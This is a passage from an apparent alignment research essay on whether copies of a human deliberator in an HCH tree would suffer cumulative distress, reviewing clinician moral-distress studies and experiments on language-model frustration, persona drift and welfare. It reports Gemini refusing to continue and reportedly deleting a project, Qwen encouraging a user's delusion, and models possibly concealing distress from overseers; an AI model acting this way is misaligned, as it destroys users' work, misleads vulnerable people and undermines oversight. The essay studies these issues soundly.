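They prefer a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. An argument that persuades a utilitarian may not persuade a defender of common-sense morality, so a bad argument will probably lead to no action. They admit that this doesn't help where doing nothing is itself dangerous, as on a motorway. They also suggest a trial in which the members see invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think premature death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger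 budget. The members don't know that the person doesn't exist. The parliament passes the trial if at least one member refuses.

A tree of Hughs is close to the opposite of this parliament. Every copy has the same temperament, education and blind spots, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade most of the others who read it. Taking the median of their answers won't help if most of them have calmly stopped caring.

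## Moral distress in clinicians and ethics committees who face grave decisions repeatedly

Researchers have studied clinicians more than any other group who face grave questions at work. An intensive care nurse might see three cases a month in which someone has to decide whether to keep a patient alive, which is more than a thousand over thirty years. If facing such questions repeatedly wears people down, nursing is a good place to look for the effect. The main complication is that nurses usually don't make these decisions themselves.

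### Knowing what is right and being unable to do it

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, in the narrow sense of knowing the right action but being obstructed by an institution. He distinguished this from a dilemma, in which there are good reasons on both sides.

In *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, Epstein and Delgado use two nursing home residents to illustrate the difference between a dilemma and moral distress. Mr. Anderson's case is a dilemma. He is 92, has advanced Alzheimer's disease and can no longer swallow properly. His children want him to have a feeding tube, the staff think it would only upset him, and both positions are reasonable. Mr. Jones's nurses have moral distress. He is 82, has dementia, and kicks and punches the people who care for him, three of whom have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are sure that he needs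 some sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors see him too briefly to realize how bad things are.

Other researchers have since widened the definition. Morley and colleagues require only a morally challenging event, psychological distress, and a direct causal link between them. The event can be a constraint, but *Legal Regulations and the Anticipation of Moral Distress of Prospective Nurses* says it can also be a dilemma or simple uncertainty. Under this wider definition, Mr. Anderson's nurses could have moral distress too.

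The wider definition includes people whom Jameton's wording leaves out even though they are clearly suffering over an ethical problem, but it also groups together problems with little in common. *What is Moral Distress?*, a green paper from the University of Essex, reviews situations that researchers have given as examples and doubts that they are all the same phenomenon. If a family asks staff to lie to a patient, for instance, the staff may feel torn rather than prevented from doing what they know is right. The remedies also differ. Mr. Jones's nurses need someone with authority to listen to them, while Mr. Anderson's might need more time to think.

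Jameton's definition is more useful for predicting what would happen to Hugh. If he can't work out whether anything matters, he is uncertain but not constrained. Most measures of moral distress, however, mix the two.

### A baseline that rises

When Mr. Jones, a violent patient, has a stroke and moves to a hospital, his nurses' distress drops sharply. Some distress remains because they remember that nobody listened to them. Researchers call this "moral residue". *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (Epstein and Hamric, 2009) proposes that the residue accumulates. The next violent patient reminds the nurses of Mr. Jones, they think "here we go again", and their distress starts from a higher level.

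Suppose that each episode adds 50 points of distress on an invented scale, and that 10 of those points remain when it ends. The table shows what happens if none of the residue fades and if half of it fades before the next episode.

| Episode | Baseline, no fading | Peak, no fading | Baseline, half fades | Peak, half fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 7.5 | 57.5 |
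| 4 | 30 | 80 | 8.8 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 90 | 9.4 | 59.4 |

Without fading, the baseline before episode n is 10 × (n − 1), and it never stops rising. If half the residue fades each time, the baseline levels off at 10 however many episodes there are. So the crescendo depends on how quickly people recover between hard cases, and a designer who spaced out Hugh's questions might do more good than one who cut their number. (A copy that remembered no earlier episode might never get past the first row.)

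Distress can't rise forever, and Epstein and Hamric expect people to reach a breaking point. Some become numb and stop noticing ethical problems. Others object more forcefully, for instance by calling in an ethics consultant. Still others burn out and may leave.

### How researchers score it

The current standard questionnaire is the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, or MMD-HP. It lists 27 situations, such as having more patients than one can safely care for, or continuing aggressive treatment because the family insists. As *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* explains, respondents rate how often each situation occurs and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. The total is

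score = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₂₇d₂₇,

where f is the frequency of a situation and d is the distress it causes. The highest possible score is 27 × 16 = 432.

Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*, tested the questionnaire on 653 staff at two academic medical centres. Nurses averaged 112 and physicians 96. A nurse would score about 112 if every situation on the list happened moderately often and bothered her moderately. Scores vary a lot between groups. The median was 128 among 340 Portuguese doctors and nurses in *Caring for patients with multimorbidity*, and 61 among 45 cancer surgeons in *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons*.

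People with high moral distress scores are more likely to want to leave their jobs. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, those considering leaving averaged 168, compared with 94 for the rest, a gap of more than a standard deviation. *Measuring moral distress in Swedish maternal and neonatal healthcare*, which used an older scale, reports that 32% of staff with high moral distress often or always intended to leave, compared with 14% of other staff. Not everyone who considers leaving does so. Eight of the 45 cancer surgeons had considered leaving an earlier post because of moral distress, and three had left. People who want a new job for other reasons may also remember distressing events more easily, which could raise their scores.

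Because the scale multiplies frequency by distress, a nurse who constantly sees futile treatment but no longer feels anything about it scores 4 × 0 = 0 for that item, the same as a nurse who has never seen any. If the crescendo ends in numbness, her total will fall as though she had recovered. Anyone who used a scale like this on Hugh should look at the two ratings separately.

### Whether it builds up

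A proper test of the crescendo would measure the same people's distress during the quiet periods between several difficult episodes and check whether it rises from one quiet period to the next. Nobody seems to have done this. Because of the pandemic, researchers did follow clinicians over time, and some of their results are relevant.

*The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (Maunder, Heeney and colleagues, 2023) followed staff at a Toronto teaching hospital for fifteen months. The main analysis covered 151 people who worked with patients. Those who felt detached from their patients in autumn 2020 had more moral distress the following spring. (Burnout researchers call this "depersonalization", but it is different from feeling unreal.) Those with more moral distress that spring were more exhausted and detached early in 2022, and more of them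 were considering leaving their jobs.

Maunder and colleagues suggest that burnout and moral distress may worsen each other. This is plausible, but their analysis used moral distress scores from only one survey, so it can't show whether anyone's baseline moral distress rose. When they predicted later burnout, they adjusted for age and job type but not for earlier burnout. People who were burnt out throughout could therefore account for much of the link between moral distress and later burnout.

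The same study provides some evidence against relying on screening. General psychological distress, confidence and resilience measured in the autumn didn't help predict moral distress in the spring once the analysis included detachment and job type. Job type did matter, with 61% of nurses in the top third of scores, compared with 18% of non-professional staff who had close contact with patients. A designer might therefore do better to change Hugh's job than to find someone tougher to do it.

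Two other studies found that distress fell over a few months. *Physicians’ Distress Related to Moral Issues and Mental Health* followed physicians for three months after a fourth wave of COVID-19. Moral distress declined, as did feelings of unreality, while burnout persisted. So did moral injury, a more serious condition that can involve guilt, shame and a sense of betrayal. Hines, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Moral Injury, Distress, and Resilience Factors among Healthcare Workers*, had expected both moral injury and psychological distress to rise between March and July 2020. Instead, moral injury stayed about the same and distress fell, according to what appears to be a summary of their study in *Identifying Sources of Moral Distress Amongst Critical Care Staff*. (The summary calls it moral distress, but Hines and colleagues used a general scale for reactions to stressful events.)

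These declines show that distress can ease within months while people remain in the same profession. They are still consistent with the crescendo model, which also predicts a drop when a crisis ends. Only data from a second or third crisis could show whether the low points were rising. The persistence of burnout and moral injury is closer to what Epstein and Hamric described, though three months isn't long.

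If moral residue accumulates, more experienced clinicians should have higher moral distress scores, but the evidence is contradictory. *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* of the MMD-HP found a weak positive link with experience. The cancer surgeons showed no clear link, and the intensive care studies in *Moral Distress Scores of Nurses Working in Intensive Care Units for Adults* had conflicting results. In the largest recent survey, *Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians* (Tutty, West and colleagues, 2026), physicians aged 65 or over had about 0.57 times the odds of high moral distress compared with those under 35.

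Such comparisons are unreliable partly because distressed people leave. Suppose that every new nurse starts at 60 points. Half of them gain 20 points a year, the other half stay at 60, and anyone who reaches 160 resigns. After four years, the average is 100. After five, only the nurses at 60 remain. A survey would show less distress among nurses with five years' experience than among those with four, even though half of the original group had resigned because of distress. Older physicians may also have more authority, and so less reason to feel powerless.

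Some evidence suggests that leaving a post helps. *Moral distress thermometer*, a Swedish study of about 80 healthcare professionals, measured distress on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had considered leaving a post but stayed averaged 3.73. Those who had left one averaged 1.92, close to the 1.64 of people who had never considered it. Moral distress therefore looks more like a feature of a particular job than a permanent injury. But the scale measures only recent distress, so it could miss residual distress that returns with the next similar case.

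### People who advise on ethics

Hospital ethics consultants, also called clinical ethicists, resemble Hugh more closely than nurses do. Someone brings them a hard question, they think about it and give advice, and somebody else acts.

For *The Emotional Impact of Clinical Ethics Work on Clinical Ethicists*, Goff, Michie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 clinical ethicists across the United States. They described sadness, anger, helplessness and grief, and several linked frequent exposure to morally distressing cases to a risk of burnout. One participant compared the work to farming, where anyone who spends all day outside will get sunburned. Another, who had recently lost a loved one to suicide, had to advise on a patient who had attempted suicide, a coincidence that earlier screening could not have ruled out.

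Goff wasn't sure that "moral distress" was the right term for what ethicists experience, because they don't provide medical care and so aren't the ones prevented from acting. In an article by the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, she suggests that they sometimes have "secondary moral distress", by analogy with people who show signs of trauma after working closely with victims. If she is right, giving Hugh a purely advisory role wouldn't fully protect him.

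Much of the strain may come from other people, though. *Counter-Transference and the Clinical Ethics Encounter* (2020) describes dealing with the emotions of patients, relatives and staff as one of the more draining parts of an ethicist's work, since tempers are usually short by the time the ethicist arrives. Hugh would get his questions as text, without facing distressed relatives in person.

Some interviewees said it helped to spend no more than two consecutive weeks on call, or to share complex cases with a team. Many relied on colleagues who did the same work. They found things harder when they were unsure of their role. Helping people find a solution gave them a lot of satisfaction.

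These interviews can't show how common distress is. A study of clinical ethicists during the pandemic called their moral distress "endemic", according to Penn Nursing, but that isn't a rate either. There seems to be even less evidence about ordinary members of ethics committees, who usually discuss cases as a group and return to their main jobs afterwards. Researchers could fairly easily give committee members and consultants the same questionnaire before and after a year of cases.

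### Doctors who assess requests to die

A doctor who receives a request for assisted dying has to judge whether the person's life should end now, and in some countries may also give the injection. Most participants in *Key challenges in providing assisted dying in Belgium* found the work emotionally heavy. It seemed hardest for those who were new to it, did it rarely or worked alone. Some very experienced physicians didn't mention any emotional difficulty.

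That is roughly the opposite of the crescendo, though here too the most distressed may have left. *Physician-assisted suicide*, an older literature review, quotes a Dutch doctor who had performed euthanasia many times and called the idea that each case gets easier "just rubbish". He said he didn't sleep for a week afterwards.

Many doctors have mixed feelings about helping patients die. According to the same review, 53% of oncologists who had helped a patient die took comfort from having done so, while 24% regretted performing euthanasia. In an American survey, 58% of doctors who had assisted a suicide felt very comfortable with their role, but only 39% would definitely do it again. The doctors in *Euthanasia requests in dementia cases* mentioned isolation, insecurity and fear, but also relief, satisfaction and even heroism.

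### Powerlessness and the question itself

A nurse in Mr. Jones's position has a grave problem and no power to solve it, so we can't tell from her distress whether the gravity of the problem or her powerlessness is responsible. Comparing groups that have only one of these, or different amounts of each, helps separate the two.

Palliative care clinicians deal with death constantly. Yet in *Addressing clinician moral distress*, a study of 302 clinicians during the pandemic, the odds of heightened moral distress were 0.40 times as high for those in geriatrics and palliative care as for those in specialties such as cardiology. Presumably this is partly because palliative care aims to make dying easier, so its clinicians can usually do what they think is right. The result suggests that frequent contact with death is not enough to cause moral distress, although people who choose palliative care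 may be unusually comfortable with death.

In the survey by Tutty and colleagues, the odds of high moral distress were 0.43 times as high for pathologists as for physicians in internal medicine subspecialties, and about three times as high for emergency physicians. Pathologists may be the closest medical equivalent to Hugh. They decide whether a tissue sample is cancer, write a report, and move on to the next one. Each answer can change someone's life, and other people act on it. Unlike "Does anything matter?", though, a pathologist's question normally has an answer that further tests can confirm.

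Many doctors who assess requests to die find the work heavy even though they have the power to refuse, so people can find grave decisions distressing without being powerless. The doctors' distress seems to come partly from responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of what Mr. Jones's nurses complained about.

Powerlessness probably explains much of the moral distress that nurses report, and an adviser would escape some of it. Hugh might still feel powerless in a different way, because he can't choose his questions or find out what anyone did with his answers. If he warned about the same danger for a year and it kept appearing in new questions, he might reasonably conclude that nobody was listening.

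### Whether it changes decisions

There is much less evidence about clinicians' decisions than about their feelings. The best-documented effect on decisions is avoidance. Some of the general practitioners in *"We need to talk!" Barriers to GPs' communication* avoided discussing assisted suicide because they feared for their own mental health. One was always relieved not to have to think about it. Their patients might then never hear about an option they had wanted to discuss. These doctors were trying to prevent distress rather than reacting to years of it, and some would have refused to take part in assisted suicide anyway.

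Distress might also make clinicians more lenient. *Narrative review of the impact on physicians of administering euthanasia* reports that most Dutch physicians feel pressure when they receive a request for euthanasia. One kind is "emotional blackmail", in which patients, relatives or colleagues push a doctor to agree against the doctor's conscience. A doctor who wanted the unpleasantness to end could say yes too easily. But in *Physicians' experiences with euthanasia*, a 2016 Dutch survey, doctors commonly mentioned the emotional burden whether they had granted or refused their most recent request, so the survey gives no clear sign that the burden pushes decisions one way.

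Some clinicians seem to work just as well when distressed. *The effect of moral distress experienced by intensive care nurses* found no significant relationship between nurses' moral distress and their attitudes to end-of-life care or their caring behaviour. However, the nurses came from a single centre and rated themselves, and a nurse who had become careless might not notice. About a third of the oncologists in the older review thought the emotional burden of assisted dying had affected their practice. Some said it had caused burnout, but others said it had made them more sympathetic listeners.

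Nobody seems to have measured directly whether distressed clinicians decide more slowly or more harshly. Researchers could write a set of realistic cases and give each clinician half of them after a bad month and half after a quiet one. Comparing each clinician's two sets of decisions would avoid the problem that distressed and calm people often work on different wards.

When clinicians leave, a hospital's decisions can change even if no individual's judgment does. In the survey by Tutty and colleagues, 34% of physicians with high moral distress intended to leave their practice within two years, compared with 18% of the others. *Adverse Moral Selection* examines how such departures affect the remaining workforce. If four members of a ten-person committee think a common treatment is cruel and three of them resign, opposition falls from 40% to about 14%, though nobody has heard a new argument.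 Burnout in AI safety could have a similar effect on that field's estimates of risk. A tree of copies would avoid this as long as the results still accounted for copies that stopped work. If the frightened or conscientious copies declined to answer and the designer averaged the rest, the result would shift in the same way.

### What reduces it

*Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of remedies for moral distress. Most tested education or discussions with an ethicist. Of the 21 studies that measured moral distress well enough to draw a conclusion, eight reported a significant reduction, four had mixed results, eight found no significant change, and one found an increase. Only four of the 32 were randomized trials, and two of these reported a reduction. The only trial that randomized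 whole groups of staff rather than individuals found no change.

This is weak support for any particular remedy, because five of the eight reductions came from studies with no comparison group. People often join a programme when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway.

Almost all the remedies were meant to help clinicians cope with a constraint or recover from it. Only one study tested a way to remove the constraint, through a policy that let nurses call in palliative care specialists without asking a doctor first. That study doesn't appear to be among the eight with a significant reduction, and Lang-Illievich and colleagues warn that such changes are largely untested rather than ineffective. Hospitals find these changes difficult to make because they require new rules about who has authority over whom.

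Hugh's designer has more freedom than a hospital does, and could let him object to a question, tell him what happened to his earlier answers, and give him someone else to talk to about hard questions. The ethicists' interviews make the last of these look especially promising, but nobody has tested it in a trial with people who do his kind of work.

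## How language models respond to the same questions

Nobody can copy a living person, so any working version of HCH would have to use language models that imitate Hugh. These models learn by predicting human text, some of it written by people who were frightened, ashamed or in despair. A model imitating Hugh could therefore slip into predicting what he would write on a bad day.

The evidence comes from what models write and the internal activity behind it. It can't show whether a model feels anything, so "distress" in a model means only output that reads like a distressed person's. Such output can affect reliability even if the model feels nothing. For example, if copy C reports 20% because it is imitating a frightened man, the copy at the top of the tree still calculates 22%.

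### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

Psychologists often measure a person's current anxiety with a questionnaire of 20 statements, such as "I am tense". People rate each statement from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 20 to 80. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave this questionnaire to GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

| What GPT-4 read before each statement | Average total |
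|---|---|
| Only the instructions | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

In people, a score up to 37 means little or no anxiety, and 45 or more means high anxiety. Each of the five stories, about 300 words long, raised the score more than neutral texts did. The one about military combat raised it to 77.2, close to the maximum. The most effective relaxation exercise, which GPT-4 had written for chatbots, lowered the average to 35.6.

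Because the stories were in the first person, GPT-4 may simply have continued the text, rating "I am tense" as the narrator of an ambush would. Ben-Zion and colleagues told it to answer for its current state, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The explanation isn't very comforting for Hugh's designer, though, because a model that reproduces a narrator's fear might also reproduce the narrator's estimates of danger.

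Ben-Zion and colleagues didn't test whether the stories made GPT-4's other answers worse, but they cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts made ChatGPT more biased and less accurate. They ran their tests between November 2023 and March 2024, so current models may respond quite differently.

### Spirals of self-criticism

More recent experiments used arithmetic instead of trauma. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models various tasks and rejected every answer. In the longest version, the task was a number puzzle with no solution, and the user replied seven times that the answer was wrong. Another model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10.

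Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had an average score of 1.5 on its first response and 5.5 on its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained a response that scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In one response that scored 6, Gemma wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". Some of the worst responses were barely coherent and ended in rows of crying faces.

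With these puzzles, as with "Does anything matter?", the model can't find an answer that will satisfy anyone and has to keep trying. This also makes them a poor test of accuracy. In one response in the 5–6 range, the model called its own struggle horrible and then answered "no solution". This was probably one of the impossible puzzles, in which case the answer was correct and Gemma was more like Ana than like copy C.

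Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to continue and said it would ignore any further message telling it that it was wrong. Soligo and colleagues also cite a press report that Gemini deleted an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. A model that stops answering or deletes the work becomes unreliable for deliberation, even if its last answer was good.

Soligo and colleagues compared three pairs of models to find out where the difference between models came from. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version its developer had trained further to be a helpful assistant. All six continued the same partly written responses. The base models showed similar amounts of frustration. Further training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When the partly written response was still neutral, the trained Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of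 its continuations, compared with 2% for the base Gemma and none for the trained Qwen and OLMo.

This seems to support the vulnerability account. The models faced the same puzzles and rejections, so most of the difference in their responses came from differences between the models themselves. Google hasn't published the details of Gemma's training, so designers can't tell what in it caused the distressed responses, but they can at least test several models and avoid those whose responses become increasingly distressed.

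The distress that models express is often about their own worth. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers artificially strengthened an internal pattern linked to distress while models completed neutral sentences ending in "I feel:". The completions mostly turned into statements like "I am a failure" and "worthless", and almost never mentioned the body. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Gemini was asked about its past and described its training as a childhood with strict parents, in which it "learned to fear the loss function" (the measure of error that training reduces). No prompt had called it anxious or ashamed. Gemini could easily have borrowed the form of its answer from the many therapy memoirs people have written.

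So a model imitating Hugh might respond calmly to the idea of extinction but express severe distress when a user tells it for the seventh time that its estimate is wrong.

### Drift away from the trained character

Philosophical conversation does seem to affect models, though in a different way. Developers train a model to play a particular character, a helpful assistant, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open models strayed from it. They had each model play up to 275 other characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a prophet, and recorded its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it handles text. The axis is the difference between two averages:

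v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation as other characters).

A response is typical of the assistant if its activations point strongly along v. On a closely related measure, "forecaster" was among the roles nearest to the assistant's end in one of the models, and "prophet" was among the furthest from it.

The researchers then had other AI systems play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed in character when they helped with code or writing. They drifted out of character in therapy-like conversations, where the user was working through emotional problems, and in philosophical conversations about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI system played the user.

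The philosophical conversations were about the model's own nature, not about death or the meaning of life. The messages that caused the most drift pushed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience was like. A question about engineered pandemics probably wouldn't cause drift, but "Is the world real, and are you?" might, especially if the model realized that it was a copy.

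Drift isn't the same as distress, and some of the characters models drift into are harmless. But in a separate test, models that had drifted further from the assistant character gave harmful answers more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than one playing an angel at about the same distance.

One case study is closer to Carla's trouble than to Ana's. A simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen 3 32B, one of the three models, told the user that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The reply doesn't sound distressed, so a designer searching the transcripts for signs of misery would have missed it.

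Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call activation capping. They set a minimum, τ, for how far the activations h must point along the axis, and correct them whenever they fall short:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the correction adds 2 to reach 5. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to get models to play bad characters, and it didn't reduce overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged and didn't encourage the delusion.

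This method would be awkward to use on Hugh, because a model that imitates Hugh is already playing a character other than the assistant. Pulling it back toward the assistant might keep it steady by making it less like him, and the designer would end up with the assistant's opinion of what matters rather than Hugh's. The designer might instead be able to measure the normal range for a calm Hugh and cap the model there, but nobody seems to have tried. The three models were also well behind the best available and had no training in extended reasoning.

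### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given little or no instruction. Nearly all of these conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. Within 30 turns, most moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes with Sanskrit, and some ended in almost empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests where the models had a specific task.

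This result is a bad sign for any scheme in which copies talk freely about philosophy. In HCH, a copy normally sends a question and receives an answer, which leaves less room for two copies to encourage each other. The result also shows that dwelling on existential questions can push a model towards apparent bliss as well as apparent misery.

Later cards focus more on distress. Soligo and colleagues note that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reported signs of distress in the model's text and internal activity, in specific cases where its reasoning was in conflict. Anthropic included a full welfare assessment in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, along with findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research. According to *Section 5*, a summary of that assessment, one practical reason for it was that distress might cause a model to act against its developers' intentions.

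A model's account of its own welfare is hard to evaluate because the developer trains the model and then asks it how it is doing. A contented answer may only show that the training rewarded contented answers. Human self-reports have a similar weakness, but people haven't been through that kind of training. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on LessWrong, credits Mythos Preview with being the first Claude model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments couldn't be trusted.

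### Context as a form of memory

A language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone has given it saved notes. Within a conversation it works from its context, which is all the text so far, including its own earlier replies. If W stands for the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and c for the context, then

chance of a given reply = P(reply | c, W).

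Starting a fresh conversation replaces c and leaves W as it was.

Ben-Zion and colleagues sent GPT-4 each of the 20 statements as a separate request and attached the story every time. No mood could carry over from one statement to the next, so the story produced the whole effect. Without the story, GPT-4 scored 30.8.

The evidence seems to conflict on how much the earlier turns of a conversation affect a model's later responses. Gemma's frustration grew over eight turns. But Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, and concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position. In one conversation, ordinary practical questions brought Qwen most of the way back from the character of a criminal information broker, rather as playing backgammon relieved Hume of his doubts.

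Part of the explanation may be that the user in the long Gemma test sent neutral rejections throughout. These messages hardly changed, so the growing frustration must have come from the rest of the context, including Gemma's own outbursts. In the conversations about philosophy and therapy, each message responded to earlier ones and so reflected some of the history. Frustration and distance from the assistant also differ, and one may last longer than the other.

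Shorter conversations should help. When Soligo and colleagues used ordinary user requests instead of puzzles, no model scored 5 or higher before the third turn, so a designer could end every conversation after two turns.

A fresh context doesn't change the weights, though, so a model with Gemma's training brings the same tendency to every new conversation. If 6% of 1,000 fresh copies became frustrated from a neutral start, about 6% of the next 1,000 would too. Each new copy also faces the same question and inherits any notes from earlier copies. A long project needs some way to hand over its results, but a frightened copy's summary may pass on its fear along with the facts.

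Models respond to the emotional tone of what they read. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro advised patients with a bulge in a brain artery. Some patients were afraid that it would burst, and others were afraid of the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of its replies to the first group and 40% to the second. It started with its recommendation in 4.5% of replies to the first group and 30% to the second. These are differences in style and don't show that the advice got worse. But if copy C sent an anxious sub-question down the tree, the copies below might well answer it differently from a calm one.

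### Training a model to stay calm

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to stay calm. Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as a success. In three-turn conversations, its average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or higher.

Training worked much better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated responses to number puzzles with calm responses to the same puzzles, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. Across all their tests, the share of responses scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions, matters of opinion and hostile users, although the training had used only puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests didn't fall. Training Gemma on calm responses alone did not work.

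But the trained model was still bad at recovering. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher. None of the models they tried recovered reliably. Once a model is in this state, starting a fresh context seems safer than offering more reassurance.

Soligo and colleagues worried that they might have taught Gemma to hide its distress, so they examined its internal layers. If the training had only changed how Gemma expressed itself, adjusting the later layers, close to the output, should have been enough. It wasn't, but adjusting a few middle layers worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them. A measure of emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the trained model processed highly frustrated text. This is fairly good evidence that the training changed more than how Gemma expressed itself. The researchers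 warn that a more capable model might learn to conceal such states and still act on them.

Other attempts to train better behaviour have been less successful. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, training models on scenarios similar to a misbehaviour test improved their results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Lindsey (2026) wrote for an Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The LessWrong commentary on welfare argues that Anthropic's attempts to fix problems with Claude Opus 4.7 caused new ones in Opus 4.8.

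Gemma's training generalized across tests of how it handles rejection, pressure and hostility, but none of those tests required it to spend hours discussing whether anything matters. If Lindsey is right about alignment training in general, a designer shouldn't assume that a model that stays polite when given impossible puzzles will also stay sensible when discussing nihilism.

Distress in models may also be getting harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A designer who checked such a model's written reasoning for signs of panic might find none, even if something like panic was occurring internally. Training that punishes distress in the written reasoning would make this problem worse, so Soligo and colleagues advise caution about it.

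Comparing answers is more direct. Ben-Zion's, Soligo's and Lu's teams did not test whether a disturbing context changes a model's forecasts, as fear and low mood seem to change people's estimates of risk. Researchers could test this cheaply with a few hundred questions that will be settled within months. They could put each question to the same model in a fresh context, after a traumatic story, after seven rejections, and after a long conversation about whether the model exists, then compare the log-odds of its forecasts. Every run would start from an identical model, which is a better control than is possible with people. The researchers could also repeat the experiment after calming training to see whether the training had steadied the forecasts or only the tone.

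## What resetting a deliberator removes and what it leaves

Starting a fresh context clears a language model's conversation but leaves its weights unchanged. Resetting a simulated Hugh similarly deletes his day and returns him to how he was on the morning the designer saved him. The reset argument can therefore be right only about harm that builds up during the day.

### A chance per question and a residue

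Suppose every question has a chance h of upsetting a fresh copy enough to spoil its answer. (This h is a probability, not the human in Harth's notation.) Suppose also that each question leaves a residue, which adds r to the chance of spoiling every later answer. If a single Hugh answers everything in a row, then

chance of spoiling answer n = h + (n − 1) × r.

A copy that always starts afresh is always on its first question, so its chance stays at h. With the invented values h = 0.001 and r = 0.000001, the expected numbers of spoiled answers are:

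| Questions | Spoiled because of h | Spoiled because of the residue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 |

Resets remove the last column and leave the middle one. In a tree of 10,000 nodes, each a copy answering one question, they cut the expected number of spoiled answers from 60 to 10. That reduction is well worth having, but the chance that the tree contains no spoiled answers is still only about 1 in 22,000. For 100 questions, resetting makes hardly any difference.

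The residue might also fade by itself. If half of it faded before each new question, as in the milder version of the crescendo model, it would never add more than r to the chance of a spoiled answer. The 10,000 questions would produce at most 0.01 extra ones on average, and a living Hugh with enough rest would do about as well as the copies.

The nearest thing to a measurement of both parts is the rise in Gemma's frustration from 1.5 to 5.5 in the puzzle tests by Soligo and colleagues. A fresh context would remove the four points that built up and leave the 1.5. (A frustrated response isn't necessarily a wrong one, so these scores don't give h or r.)

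According to the reset argument, h should be close to zero for a healthy person, because the questions take much longer than one episode to upset them. The experiments with reminders of death suggest that this is true of most people over 15 minutes. But repeated checking made healthy people distrust their memories in about the same time, and Mill's crisis followed a single question. A value of 0.001 fits this evidence, but so does one ten times larger or smaller.

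The average of h also doesn't show where the failures are. The reset argument depends on most copies getting harmless pieces, such as a sum or a birth rate. Suppose only 1% of the 10,000 nodes get an upsetting question, but each of those has a 10% chance of going wrong. Then h still averages 0.001 and the tree still contains about ten spoiled answers, but all of them are answers to the 100 upsetting questions, which are probably the reason the tree was worth building. If splitting a question makes it less upsetting, the spoiled answers will also tend to be near the top, where few copies remain to catch a mistake.

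### Why more copies don't cancel the mistake

The obvious fix is to give every question to three copies and take the median. If the copies fail independently, at least two of the three go wrong about 3h² of the time, or three times in a million. The expected number of spoiled answers in 10,000 questions falls from ten to 0.03.

But h could also be 0.001 because one question in a thousand upsets every copy of Hugh that reads it. Then all three copies go wrong together, and about ten of the 10,000 answers are still spoiled. Christiano makes this distinction in *universality and security amplification*. He imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and he thinks a large group could cope with one copy having such a day. But if a clever argument could persuade a copy to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

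Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the copies always make the same ones. If each copy's error has variance s², then

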